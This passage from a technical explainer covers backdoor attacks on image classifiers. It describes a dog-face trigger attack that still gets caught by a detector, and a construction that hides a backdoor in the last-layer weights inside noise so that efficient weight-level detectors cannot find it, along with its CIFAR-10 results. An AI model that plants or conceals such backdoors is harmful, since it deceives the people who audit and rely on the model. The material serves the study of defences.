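Yang and colleagues also designed an attack to exploit this weakness, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target. In its strongest version, the features of triggered images had an average similarity of 0.64 with those of real dogs, close to the 0.67 among real dogs. The detector still succeeded in 90% of runs. Evidently, the features can differ even when the averages are similar, as was also the case for embeddings.

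This approach needs a classifier whose labels include the attacker's target. As with Neural Cleanse, a defender who builds a classifier for a different task may find nothing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find in the weights

So far, the evidence on whether detectors work has come from individual experiments. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove that no detector that runs in a reasonable time can find its backdoor. Earlier proofs of this kind, for defenders who can read the weights, covered only single-layer networks with random weights. The new construction starts from an ordinary trained image classifier, such as a convolutional network or a vision transformer.

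The attacker changes the weights of the last layers by adding a weak signal hidden in random noise. To define what a defender can't detect, Choudhary and colleagues compare the attacked model with the original classifier plus the same kind of noise but no signal. If the original classifier's decisions are clear enough (the paper calls this a margin condition), the noise doesn't change any of its labels, so the noisy version counts as clean.

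Telling the two apart is then at least as hard as a known statistical problem, sparse PCA detection. Someone receives a set of vectors with d components and has to decide between two explanations:

y ~ N(0, I)  or  y ~ N(0, I + θ v vᵀ)

In the first case, the vectors are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction. In the second, the variance is higher by θ along one unknown direction v, which has only k nonzero components. The spectral test faced a similar problem when directions that had high variance by chance hid a small displacement.

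A defender who knows that v is sparse could in principle search every choice of non-zero components, but with d = 512 and k = 22 there are more than 10³⁸ of them. The hardness assumption is that when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough, no algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size can do noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved this, though it follows from a widely believed assumption about how hard it is to find hidden groups in random networks. If the hardness assumption is true, no efficient detector can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy clean one, even with full access to the weights.

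With this kind of undetectability, the two sets of models may be very different statistically, but finding the difference would take too long. A small total variation distance, by contrast, limits every possible test, however slow.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points. The inversion methods Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 over nine combinations of network and dataset, where 0 means guessing. The loss of accuracy is a possible weak point in the attack. If the noise causes it, the noisy model doesn't behave exactly like the original. If the hidden signal causes it, a defender who knows how accurate the noisy clean model should be could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. The hardness assumption applies as d becomes very large, so it doesn't rule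 out a small advantage in a network of ordinary size.

The backdoor is provably hidden in the weights but still visible in the outputs. By Choudhary and colleagues' definition, the attack succeeds only if nearly all triggered inputs get the target label. With ten equally common labels, the target makes up 10% of clean labels, and the total variation distance between triggered and clean labels is at least 0.83. Anyone with a collection of triggered images can run them through the model and see that almost all of them get the same label.

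DRUPE makes a backdoored model's outputs look more ordinary, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights will hide the backdoor, and Yang and colleagues detected some DRUPE backdoors without any triggered images. In principle, a guarantee that the weights hide the backdoor also covers trigger inversion, because a defender with the weights can run any efficient search on them. It doesn't cover checks on incoming inputs, because the attacker has to include the trigger in an input to use the backdoor.
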